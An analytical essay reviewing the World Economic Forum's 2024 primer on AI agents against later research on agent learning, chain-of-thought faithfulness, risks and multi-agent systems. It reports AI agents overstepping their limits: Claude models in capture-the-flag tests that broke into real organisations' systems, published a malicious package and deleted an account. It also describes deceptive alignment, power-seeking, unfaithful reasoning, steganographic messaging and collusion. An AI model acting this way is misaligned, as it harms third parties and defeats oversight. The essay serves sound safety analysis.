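# The World Economic Forum's 2024 Primer on AI Agents and Their Governance

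## What is the primer, and what does it say AI agents are and can do?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, with some independence, to reach a set goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about flights, an agent can compare flights, pick one and book it. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. *Navigating the AI Frontier* is a 28-page introduction to AI agents for business leaders and policymakers. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the yearly Davos meeting, published it with the consultancy Capgemini on 16 December 2024. The primer covers what agents are, how developers build them and what could go wrong, and ends by calling for new ways to govern them.

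### Who wrote it

The primer comes from Safe Systems and Technologies, a working group of chief science officers and companies that produce AI, within the Forum's AI Governance Alliance. Three of the primer's six named authors, Benjamin Larsen, Cathy Li and Stephanie Teeuwen, work on AI and data policy at the Forum. The other three work at Capgemini, Olivier Denti as a data architect, Jason DePerro as a design lead for AI products and Efi Raili as a safety specialist.

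The primer also acknowledges 80 outsiders. More than half work for companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Huawei and Tencent. Others are academics from Caltech, Berkeley and MIT, and a few work for AI safety organisations, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Only one, Francis Bilodeau of Canada's innovation ministry, holds a government post, and nobody on the list comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. The acknowledgements don't indicate what each person contributed. According to the disclaimer, the World Economic Forum "facilitated and endorsed" the process, but the results do not necessarily represent its views or those of its members and partners. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the primer as the Forum's official position or as a consensus of the 80.

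### The definition

The primer bases its definition of an agent on ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. It defines an agent as an entity that senses "percepts" (sound, text, images, pressure) through sensors and responds to its environment through effectors. A sensor can be hardware, such as a camera, or software, such as a database query. An effector can likewise be a robot arm or a command to another program.

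The primer adds that agents generally have two further properties. Autonomy is the ability to operate and decide without constant human intervention. Authority is the set of permissions and access rights that allow an agent to perform specific actions. The distinction is a good one because an agent can have much of one property and little of the other. An agent that plans a whole business trip unaided but can only read the calendar has a lot of autonomy and very little authority. A payroll script that moves millions every month by a fixed rule has a lot of authority and very little autonomy. Unfortunately, the primer hardly uses the distinction afterwards, and its discussion of risk focuses almost entirely on autonomy.

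Definitions like this one have come in for criticism. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven official and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act and guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and compared them with the technical documentation of six AI developers. The primer is not in their sample, so their findings are no verdict on it, but they do supply a list of things to check. They describe four recurring errors:

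- Describing software in the vocabulary of human thought, as a thing that "reasons" and "judges".
- Treating "agentic" as a synonym for "several agents working together", when one model with the right tools is already an agent.
- Treating autonomy as a sliding scale, when the step from a model to an agent is a change in how the software works.
- Claiming that agents learn and remember, when the underlying model stays the same.

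The primer avoids the confusion with multi-agent systems, which it treats as a separate and later development. It uses a lot of human vocabulary, but so does the alternative that Osmond and Jego propose, in which an agentic system works by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Their objection to degrees of autonomy also seems too strong. They explain autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before the software acts, which looks a lot like a matter of degree, since a developer can require that step for payments and drop it for web searches. Their complaint about learning is more serious for the primer, and the evidence on it comes further down.

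### One request, step by step

The primer's worked example is an in-car voice assistant that handles navigation, entertainment and climate control. Suppose the driver says that the car needs charging before it gets home. The microphone picks this up as user input and passes it to the control centre, the software that moves information between the other parts. The control centre sends the request to the model, here an LLM. A planning component uses the model's output to set up the steps: check the remaining range, find chargers near the route, and compare the delays. Memory supplies the home address and the driver's habits, while tools fetch the live traffic and the map. Finally, the effectors change the route and notify the driver.

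What the list of parts leaves rather vague is how they produce action. Osmond and Jego give the mechanics. The surrounding program prompts the model to generate text, reads that text as a call to some function, executes the function, pastes the result back into the model's input, and repeats this until a stopping condition holds. The model in the car therefore never touches the navigation system. It writes a line of text, and ordinary code treats the line as a command. This is also where authority sits in practice: if the manufacturer has not connected the assistant to the brakes, no output of the model can brake the car. (In the primer's larger example, other agents do the braking, and the assistant is one member of an agent system that drives the car.)

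### Four types and five sectors

The primer sorts agents into four types, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A simple reflex agent, such as a spam filter that matches keywords, applies fixed rules to what it senses now and ignores the past. A model-based agent also follows rules, but it stores earlier observations, as a robot vacuum cleaner does with its map of the rooms. A goal-based agent plans ahead, like a chess engine choosing moves that lead towards a win. A utility-based agent, such as a self-driving system that balances safety, efficiency and comfort, scores the possible outcomes so that it can trade one aim against another.

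Decision theory formalizes the last type as an agent that gives each outcome s a number U(s), its utility, and estimates the probability P(s | a) that action a will lead to s. The agent then takes the action with the highest sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes.

As for what agents are good for, the primer expects benefits in five areas:

| Area | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Software | Agents generate, run and check code, and developers move to more valuable work |
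| Health | Better diagnosis and personalised treatment, shorter hospital stays, relief for specialists where they are scarce |
| Customer service | Personalised support around the clock |
| Education | Material that adapts to each student, instant feedback, help with grading |
| Finance | Better fraud detection, trading strategies and personal financial advice |

The table is best read as a list of places to look for benefits, since nearly all of it is in the conditional and it gives no numbers. The health entry cites a Royal Academy of Engineering report and the customer service entry cites an earlier Forum publication, while the other three cite nothing. Larsen and Li are more definite about software in a companion article, *AI agents can empower human potential while navigating risks*, where they write that agents "already assist" with code.

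### A textbook classification is not a history

A chart in the primer presents the four types as an evolution, from anti-virus software to a smart thermostat, a chess program and the self-driving car, with multi-agent systems as the future. The conclusion describes the same progression, starting with "the early days of simple reflex agents".

The types don't form a historical sequence, because they are defined by what information a program uses to choose an action, not by when it was developed. A 2025 survey, *AI Agents*, presents the same types as designs. The primer's own examples are also out of chronological order. Deep Blue, which was goal-based because it searched ahead for winning moves, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the Nest smart thermostat, an example of a type the primer places earlier, went on sale in 2011. Later types don't replace earlier ones either. The primer presents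 its car assistant as an advanced agent, but the assistant's low-fuel alert is a plain condition–action rule.

Actual histories of the field differ from the primer's account. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a sequence of symbolic agents, then agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then agents built on LLMs. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) traces today's designs to reactive control, deliberative planning and "belief-desire-intention" models, which represent an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups belief-desire-intention models with robotic assistants and swarms. The primer leaves out the belief-desire-intention tradition, although that tradition tried to formalise the primer's own subject.

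The primer also wrongly dates the introduction of neural networks to the 1990s. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) cites research from 1989 on how such networks lose old knowledge when they train on new tasks, so they must have been introduced before then.

### Are agents built on LLMs "utility-based"?

According to the primer's executive summary, the progression of AI agents now includes "more sophisticated utility-based AI agents" with memory, planning and tools. That description fits agents built on LLMs. But the primer also defines utility-based agents as agents that use a utility function to score every potential state, and an LLM has no such component, since it computes probabilities for the next piece of text.

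The best case for the label comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and had 23 LLMs choose between pairs of them, many times and in both orders. Then they fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome gets a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

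P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In words, the further apart two outcomes lie on the scale, the more reliably the model picks the higher one. The fit improved with the size of the model. Circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest ones. So something like a consistent ranking is there, and a researcher can recover it from outside.

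Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the ranking affects what models do, using seven models. They first repeated the fitting, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices they had held back. Next they gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the texts written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, because when the researchers added an exhortation to do well, the texts written with it won 76.8% of the time.

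A ranking that has no effect on essay quality might still affect a choice between two actions. Zhou and Ackerman mention related work in which preferences were consistent with donation advice and refusals. But the evidence supports "utility-based" only as a description of observed choices, whereas the primer defines the term by how the agent works internally. An engineer who builds a utility function into a car can look up how much weight it gives comfort against safety, which nobody can do for an LLM.

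### Do they learn during use?

The primer says that AI agents learn. It describes learning as "intrinsic to the model", which improves as it gathers more input. Guidance from the government of New South Wales similarly says that an agent "adapts continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego criticise that guidance, arguing that standard agents run on a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) do not change after release. Such agents can seem to remember earlier sessions because software stores text from them and pastes it into the model's input.

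Osmond and Jego are right that the model is frozen. *Memento-Skills* (2026) likewise describes most LLM agents as frozen, and attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant updates. The 1989 problem also remains, since an update that helps with one task can damage performance on another. But their conclusion that an agent with a growing memory "has not changed at all" is hard to defend, because researchers who build these agents define learning more broadly. *Continual Learning Exam* defines it as an update to the stored state around the model, to the weights, or to both. *Learning on the Job* (2026) treats a frozen agent's memory as the part that is trained.

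*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides good measurements of how much each route contributes. The researchers ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code repository or repairing queries to one database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

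| What carried over between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Records of earlier attempts, weights frozen (best method) | 49.4% |
| The same records, plus weight updates by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from storing text. But agents with records of old attempts often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the weight updates partly restored both habits.

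The primer is right that agents can improve with use, but mostly wrong about where the improvement happens, which matters to anyone who has to oversee an agent. A company can read, edit or delete a memory store, but it can't do that with a change spread across billions of weights. But an agent that goes from 29% to 49% without any change to its model is a different product from the one somebody tested before release, and an inspector who looks only at the model will miss the difference.

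### Does the written reasoning show how they decided?

Many agents write out intermediate steps before they act, a technique called chain-of-thought. The primer presents this as transparent, "as each step of the model's underlying reasoning is reproduced in natural language." Larsen and Li repeat this claim, which has since lost more credibility than any other examined here.

One way to test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer is to plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that points to answer B, and see whether the model switches to B and mentions the remark in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites earlier figures of 25%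 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend somewhat on who or what grades the reasoning, but grading error could not plausibly account for the gap between 40% and full disclosure.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a decision that agents make constantly, whether to use a tool, rather than answers to multiple-choice questions. From the internal activity of two small models, they could predict the decision with high accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. They then pushed that internal signal in the opposite direction, which reversed the decision in up to 79% of examples. The model's reasoning often supported the new decision without resistance. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it could not play music, but after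 the signal was changed, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100.

Other evidence, however, shows that written reasoning can affect an agent's actions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to decide whether to move log files, some of which were locked. The experimenters prepared each history in two versions, one with a given file locked and one with it unlocked. Completing one version with the reasoning written for the other changed which files the agent moved. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) helps to reconcile the two sets of results. Jia and Mu corrupted one number in a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. On primary-school maths, the final answer went wrong only 3.9% of the time, because the model mostly ignored its own text. On harder multistep arithmetic, it went wrong 64.5% of the time. The written steps therefore seem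 to affect the answer mainly when the model needs them to solve the problem.

Even when some steps matter, reading them does not reveal which ones do. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step by rerunning the model many times from that point. Of two nearly identical remarks about checking for an error, one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges that saw only the text were poor at telling such steps apart.

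Most of these experiments used small models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The most useful result for someone running an agent is probably from Wang (2026), *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, who had LLM agents play poker and checked every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the move it announced more than 99% of the time. But in a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, the announced move contradicted the rule the agent had just written down, almost always on the cautious side. In one hand, it should have raised according to its own numbers and rule, but it called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". An operator could rely on the announcements to know what the agent was about to do, but the reasons it gave were much less dependable.

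## Which risks does the primer list, and do its remedies match them?

The primer lists nine risks of AI agents in three groups (technical, socioeconomic and ethical) and suggests six remedies under the same headings. The entries vary widely in detail, from several paragraphs on malfunction, with definitions and sources, to a single sentence on ethical dilemmas.

The first technical risk is malfunction. An agent can fail because of an inaccurate sensor, as older machines do, but also because its language model produces a plausible but wrong answer. The next risks are malicious use and security weaknesses. Criminals can write more convincing scams in greater volume, and people with little expertise could launch large cyberattacks. The last technical risk is that agents are difficult to test. If an agent can respond differently to similar inputs, it is hard to show that it will perform reliably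 in every situation, and engineers who design fail-safes don't know which failures to plan for.

The primer lists four socioeconomic risks. One, over-reliance and disempowerment, covers people who hand high-stakes tasks to agents and don't notice when something goes wrong, and people who become isolated because they talk to agents instead of each other. The others are societal resistance to agents, job displacement (mainly in routine work such as manufacturing and administration) and the cost of securing and managing the systems. Resistance and cost are odd entries on a list that also includes fraud, because they are risks to a company's plans for agents, not dangers that agents pose to anyone.

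The primer's ethical risks are dilemmas in automated decisions, for which it gives no example, and lack of transparency. When nobody can explain why an agent made a decision, errors and biases stay hidden, and it is unclear who is morally and legally responsible.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The primer divides malfunctions into capability failures and goal-related failures. In a capability failure, the agent cannot do the task, as when a booking agent misreads a time zone and reserves the wrong night. In a goal-related failure, the agent is highly capable but pursues the wrong goal. The distinction comes from Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study written mostly by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. The primer defines three goal-related failures in one sentence each and gives no examples, but Gabriel and colleagues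 provide some examples.

Specification gaming means using a loophole to satisfy the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. In one boat-racing game, the designers wanted an agent to complete the course, so they rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The agent instead circled through a loop of targets, which scored more points than racing. The primer places such loopholes in the agent's "programming", but here the program worked as written and the mistake was in the reward.

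Goal misgeneralization is when an AI wrongly applies a goal it learned in training to a new situation. Researchers trained an agent on a platform game where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept heading right. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and nothing in its training distinguished the two. Similarly, Gopher, an early LLM, was given a prompt with ten examples in which an assistant asked for two unknown values before doing a calculation. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

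A system is deceptively aligned if it appears to share the intended goals during training or testing but has different ones. In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant trained on human approval comes to pursue clicks on the "accept" button instead of good code. It works out that its developers would shut it down for unsafe behaviour, so it hides its actions while it steals money to bribe people into clicking. In April 2024, Gabriel and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed deceptive alignment, whereas the other two failures already occurred in existing systems. The primer lists all three without mentioning this difference.

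These failures need different remedies. Developers can reduce specification gaming by correcting the feedback they give in training. That doesn't help with goal misgeneralization, because the feedback in the coin game was already correct. Developers instead have to find new situations in which the agent goes wrong. A deceptively aligned agent would behave well in those tests, so Gabriel and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will help.

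The primer also warns that agents might pursue "power-seeking instrumental goals", but does not explain why they would. Gabriel and colleagues give an argument that assumes an agent carries out whichever plan gets the highest score, that more money or power always makes a higher score possible, and that what the score measures differs a lot from what people want. Plans that acquire resources and prevent a shutdown will then tend to score highest, whatever the score measures. The argument needs all of these assumptions, and Gabriel and colleagues report no scientific consensus on whether such behaviour could threaten human existence.

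### What the primer took from its sources, and what it left out

The other main source is *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which the primer cites for automated attacks, over-reliance and monitoring. The primer also takes from that paper, almost word for word, a warning that agents without a human in the loop may take several consequential actions in rapid succession before anyone notices. It cites no source for its entries on societal resistance, jobs, cost and ethical dilemmas.

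Chan and colleagues describe five risks. The primer lists two of them, malicious use and over-reliance, and mentions collusion between agents elsewhere. It leaves out delayed and diffuse impacts, apart from a remark about long-term effects on thinking and mental well-being. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and then evaluates those hired. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anybody identified it, and the worst effects might be visible only across many companies. The primer also omits sub-agents, which an agent can create by calling copies of itself. Each sub-agent adds another possible point of failure, and stopping the original agent may not stop its sub-agents.

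The primer changed some of what it took from Chan and colleagues. They write that users may not notice a malfunction because they lack expertise, and may find an agent hard to stop because other systems would fail or competitors would get ahead. In the primer, lack of expertise is instead the reason an agent is hard to disable. This makes over-reliance look like a problem that education could solve, but a company that depends on an agent may understand it well and still be unable to turn it off.

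The primer makes a similar slip in its remedies. Chan and colleagues want information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, but the primer applies those words to the use of information. This changes the question from who runs which agents in society to how a single system handles its data.

That may help to explain the primer's most important omission, agent identifiers. Chan and colleagues propose these alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. The primer's "behavioural monitoring" covers real-time monitoring and arguably some activity logging. An identifier marks an action as the work of an AI agent and can show which one. In a request to a bank's software, it could be a simple header. It can also link to a record of the agent's user, developer and deployer. A regulator that heard an agent was running a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions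 to this record and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

There are good reasons to hesitate over identifiers. Even Chan and colleagues don't call for their immediate adoption, because detailed information about agents is often information about their users, which governments or companies could abuse. But the primer gives no reason to hesitate, and continuous monitoring raises the same privacy problem. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey from the same month, includes all three measures. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classed identity infrastructure and logging as "foundational" controls. It recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same model can do different things.

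### Six remedies for nine risks

The table below matches each risk with the primer's remedy for it. Some of the matches are judgement calls, because the primer sorts its remedies by group and doesn't always name the risk each one addresses.

| Group | Risk | Specific remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Malfunction | Transparency through behavioural monitoring, with thresholds and alerts |
| Technical | Malicious use and security weaknesses | None |
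| Technical | Difficulty of testing | None |
| Socioeconomic | Over-reliance and disempowerment | Public education |
| Socioeconomic | Societal resistance | A forum to collect public concerns |
| Socioeconomic | Job displacement | Careful deployment, with retraining for workers |
| Socioeconomic | Cost | None |
| Ethical | Dilemmas in automated decisions | Clear ethical guidelines |
| Ethical | Lack of transparency | Behavioural monitoring again; nothing specific on legal accountability |

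Even the remedies the primer does list cover less than they appear to. The primer recommends public education against over-reliance in "social interactions", which leaves out companies that let an agent run a high-stakes process. The two monitoring entries also describe different things. The technical one means watching what an agent does, while the ethical one means letting users trace why it did it, which is much harder because agents' written reasoning can be unreliable.

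The primer's worst gap is in malicious use. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the AI developer Anthropic said in November 2025 it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse. So the primer was right to warn about automated attacks and fraud, but it left out biological misuse, although Chan and colleagues had warned that agents might help untrained groups develop harmful biological or chemical tools.

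Gabriel and colleagues had already devoted a section to remedies for this before the primer appeared. They recommend red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a safety review before release. After release, they want developers to be able to disable or restrict an agent quickly and to share what they learn from incidents. They also discuss testing what a model can do and what it tends to do. Larsen and Li call for rigorous testing, security measures and fail-safes in their companion article, but the primer mentions fail-safes only in its discussion of risks, where it says they are essential but could be hard to design.

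Legal accountability is another gap. The primer lists it among the challenges that "must be addressed" and presents monitoring as a way to increase accountability. But a record of what an agent did doesn't settle whether the user, the deployer or the developer should pay for the damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests starting by assigning operational accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

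### Is that a fair test?

A defender of the primer could reply that its lists are not meant to be complete. It introduces both risks and remedies as "examples", describes itself as a "first step" and calls for further research. It also argues that the risk of harm depends largely on where an agent is used. A small error can be serious in healthcare but trivial in customer service, so on this view no general list would be enough, and each organisation should analyse the risks of its own application and choose remedies to fit.

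This is a good answer to the complaint about cost and a decent one to the risk of malfunction. It works less well for malicious use, because the criminal chooses the context, and a company that carefully analyses its own application will learn little about what someone else might do with the same agent. The customer service example is also too simple. A customer service agent that answers questions about opening hours is low-risk, but one that can issue refunds or change account details is not.

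### Four incidents from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, tests in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

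In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional company would regularly install a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, so it published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% during the incident. Anthropic suggests that its models may be biased towards assuming they are in a simulation because many training environments are simulations. The closest entry on the primer's list is goal misgeneralization, but it matches only loosely, since the model carried over an assumption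 about its surroundings more than a goal.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target, downloading users' email addresses and deleting an account. When researchers paused the transcript and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It had treated being able to reach the site as permission. In reruns from that point, it interacted with the site about 69% of the time, but only 23% when the researchers added a banner denying access. This resembles specification gaming, in that the model followed an instruction to find the flag and nobody had told it where not to look. But it gained nothing from the loophole because the flag wasn't on the site.

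An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into another organisation's system. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be realistic, against 31% in the original run. The model could therefore read the evidence better than it did, and Anthropic attributes the difference to a bias towards continuing the task. The model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in reruns from that moment it stopped only 5.5% of the time.

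The primer warns that people may find it hard to disable an agent, but in the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't get anyone to let it stop. The case began with a capability failure, when the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that another machine was using. The model tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work, and seven more attempts to give up also failed. It then broke into an outsider's machine.

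Of the risks the primer lists, the difficulty of testing best matches all four. Anthropic's earlier checks gave it no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the tests themselves caused the damage, a possibility the primer doesn't cover. As far as Anthropic could tell, none of the four was a case of deceptive alignment, since it found no attempt to hide actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. None was malicious use either, because the primer's entry on cyberattacks is about people who misuse agents, and these attacks had no human attacker.

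Lack of transparency fits too. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

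The warning about rapid actions without a human in the loop applies, though the problem was less the speed than the lack of a human. Claude Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 70 and published the package at around action 1,400, so someone checking every few hours might well have stopped it, but nobody did. The earliest of the cases Anthropic reported in July dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

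The primer calls for a human in the loop "at appropriate steps", and the timing of an intervention also matters. In reruns of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, which supports the primer's choice of monitoring as its one technical measure. But monitoring can miss behaviour that its designers didn't anticipate, and an agent's own account of events can mislead it. Keeping the tests off the internet was the more basic safeguard, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. The primer's remedies don't include restricting what an agent can reach.

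The incidents also complicate the claim that risk depends on context. Anthropic concluded that advanced agents can be a substantial threat even in an exercise against fictional companies with no sensitive data. A risk analysis based on the intended context would have rated these tests as low-risk, because the people running them were wrong about what the agents could reach.

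## What does the primer say about systems of many agents?

Most of the nine risks in the primer, like the four incidents of 2026, concern a single agent. But the primer predicts that agents will increasingly work in groups, and it explains how with three examples, each of which includes the one before.

### From one agent to a city of them

The in-car assistant is a single AI agent. A self-driving car is an AI agent system, in which several specialised agents share data and work toward one goal. Perception and localization agents use cameras, other sensors and GPS to map the surroundings and find the car's position. A planning agent chooses the best path for the traffic, weather and road conditions, and a control agent steers and brakes. The assistant interacts with the passenger. City traffic is a multi-agent system, where independent agents and agent systems collaborate, compete or negotiate.

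The level depends on whether the agents share a goal, not on how many there are. A car with fifty agents is one agent system if they all serve the same trip, while two cars negotiating over a gap form a multi-agent system. This distinction is useful because agents with a shared goal can misunderstand each other but have no reason to work against each other. The World Economic Forum's second paper on agents, *AI Agents in Action* (2025), blurs the distinction by counting an agent with specialised sub-agents as part of a multi-agent system.

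The primer describes two designs for an agent system. In a "mixture-of-agents", each agent works on the output of the previous one, as on an assembly line. In central orchestration, a coordinator calls the agents and manages each one's inputs and outputs, which is roughly how the self-driving car works. The first design is simpler, but an early mistake reaches every later agent. With central orchestration, the coordinator can repeat or skip a step, but the whole system depends on it.

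Independent agents need other arrangements. In a network, all of them can communicate with one another and reach a consensus. The primer gives the example of self-driving cars parking in a tight space, where consensus works because every car aims to avoid a collision. When agents have different goals and may be unable to reach a consensus, a supervisor agent mediates, for instance between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that can't agree on a deal.

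### The full car park

In the primer's example of a city, an agent system controls each traffic signal and exchanges information with nearby signals, public transport, emergency services and car parks. Cars share their speed and location and the state of the road. After an accident, the agents reroute traffic, change the signal timings, call the emergency services and warn drivers and pedestrians to stay away. If a car park is full, the system can send cars to one further away, even though the driver and the car's agent would prefer to park nearby.

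This conflict is mild if the car park really is full, because the driver can't park there anyway and a message saying so would be enough. The conflict is greater if three spaces are left and the system turns a car away to keep a junction clear or to save the spaces for someone else, because one driver then loses so that others gain. It also matters whether the system advises the car or commands it, but the primer doesn't discuss that question of authority here.

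The primer's closest answer to whose goal should win is its description of the supervisor, which can "prioritize the MAS's objectives while considering each agent's unique goals" (MAS stands for multi-agent system). So the system's objectives come first, but somebody has to choose them. In a city, an elected council could choose them. In the case of the buyer and the seller, the supervisor might well belong to a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale, and a compromise that suits the marketplace may suit neither the buyer nor the seller.

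Accountability is no clearer. Suppose a parking service wrongly reports free spaces, the signals send forty cars towards them, and the queue delays an ambulance. The parking operator, the city and the carmakers all contributed, though only one agent made a mistake. In a Cooperative AI Foundation report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate two legal problems in cases like this. The first is that it is often unclear who is liable for even a single agent, since liability usually requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user could have expected the harm, perhaps nobody is liable. The second is how to divide responsibility among several agents' owners. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one responsible party, could help with the second problem, but only once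 the law has established who the responsible parties are.

Babak Hodjat, a technology executive at Cognizant whom the primer acknowledges, argues in *How to ensure the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems*, an article on the Forum's website, that humans will remain "the sole bearers of responsibility" for the foreseeable future and should approve riskier actions. This rules out blaming the software but doesn't identify which human is responsible. The city described in the primer also reacts to accidents in real time "with minimal human intervention", which leaves little opportunity for anyone to approve a detour.

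### Predictable or adaptable messages

The main technical problem the primer raises is interoperability, the ability of agents from different makers to exchange information and work together. The agents need a common protocol, a set of rules for their messages, and the primer describes two kinds.

People write a predefined protocol in advance. A car park might have three messages: open, full and closed. Every car can interpret them and engineers can predict what will follow, but there is no message for a car park whose lower floor has flooded. Agents develop an emergent protocol themselves, often through reinforcement learning. If training rewards them for keeping traffic moving, they may well come up with a signal for the flooded floor. However, a person reading the log might see only a string of numbers, and decoding such signals is an open research problem. The primer says people should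 be able to read what agents exchange. That requirement is a strong argument against emergent protocols in a city, though the primer doesn't draw this conclusion.

The primer mentions human language only in passing, as another way for agents to communicate. Hodjat gives it much more weight, arguing that LLMs have a universal protocol from the start because they understand ordinary language. An agent that receives a request in plain words can work out which of its tools to use, so replacing the software behind it causes less trouble. Hodjat concedes that ordinary language is ambiguous and reduces consistency somewhat, and expects that standards will still have to emerge. Hammond and colleagues also cite research showing that AI agents can hide information in readable, innocent-looking messages, a technique called steganography.

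### What can go wrong between agents

The primer has no separate list of multi-agent risks, but it says that agents might collude with other misaligned agents and that poorly understood messages could lead to "misunderstandings or misaligned actions". Otherwise it mostly presents multi-agent systems as an improvement on single agents, with more resilience and a wider range of skills.

The 2025 paper goes further and names five ways interactions between agents fail. The table applies them to city traffic and lists the closest category to each in Hammond and colleagues, who distinguish three failure modes and seven risk factors that can lead to them.

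| Failure in the 2025 paper | What it could look like in traffic | Closest category in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration drift: connected agents lack shared context | A new parking agent counts reserved spaces as free, and the signals plan around its figures | Miscoordination |
| Semantic misalignment: agents interpret one instruction differently | "Clear the lane" sends one car left and another right | Miscoordination |
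| Security and trust gaps | A fake car park agent collects drivers' locations | Multi-agent security |
| Cascading effects: one failure spreads | One faulty signal jams the next ten junctions | Network effects |
| Systemic complexity: failures become hard to predict or trace | Thousands of cars reroute at once and create a new jam | Destabilising dynamics |

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues closely resembles the lane example. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. This is unsurprising because the researchers built the clash into the training and the models had no chance to agree on a side. But each model followed its own rules correctly, so testing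 either one alone would have revealed no fault.

The more important difference is that none of the five failures in the 2025 paper covers ordinary conflict or collusion. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal and still fail. They call it conflict when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none, and collusion when agents cooperate where they should compete. The dispute over the last three parking spaces is a conflict, so it isn't on the 2025 paper's list.

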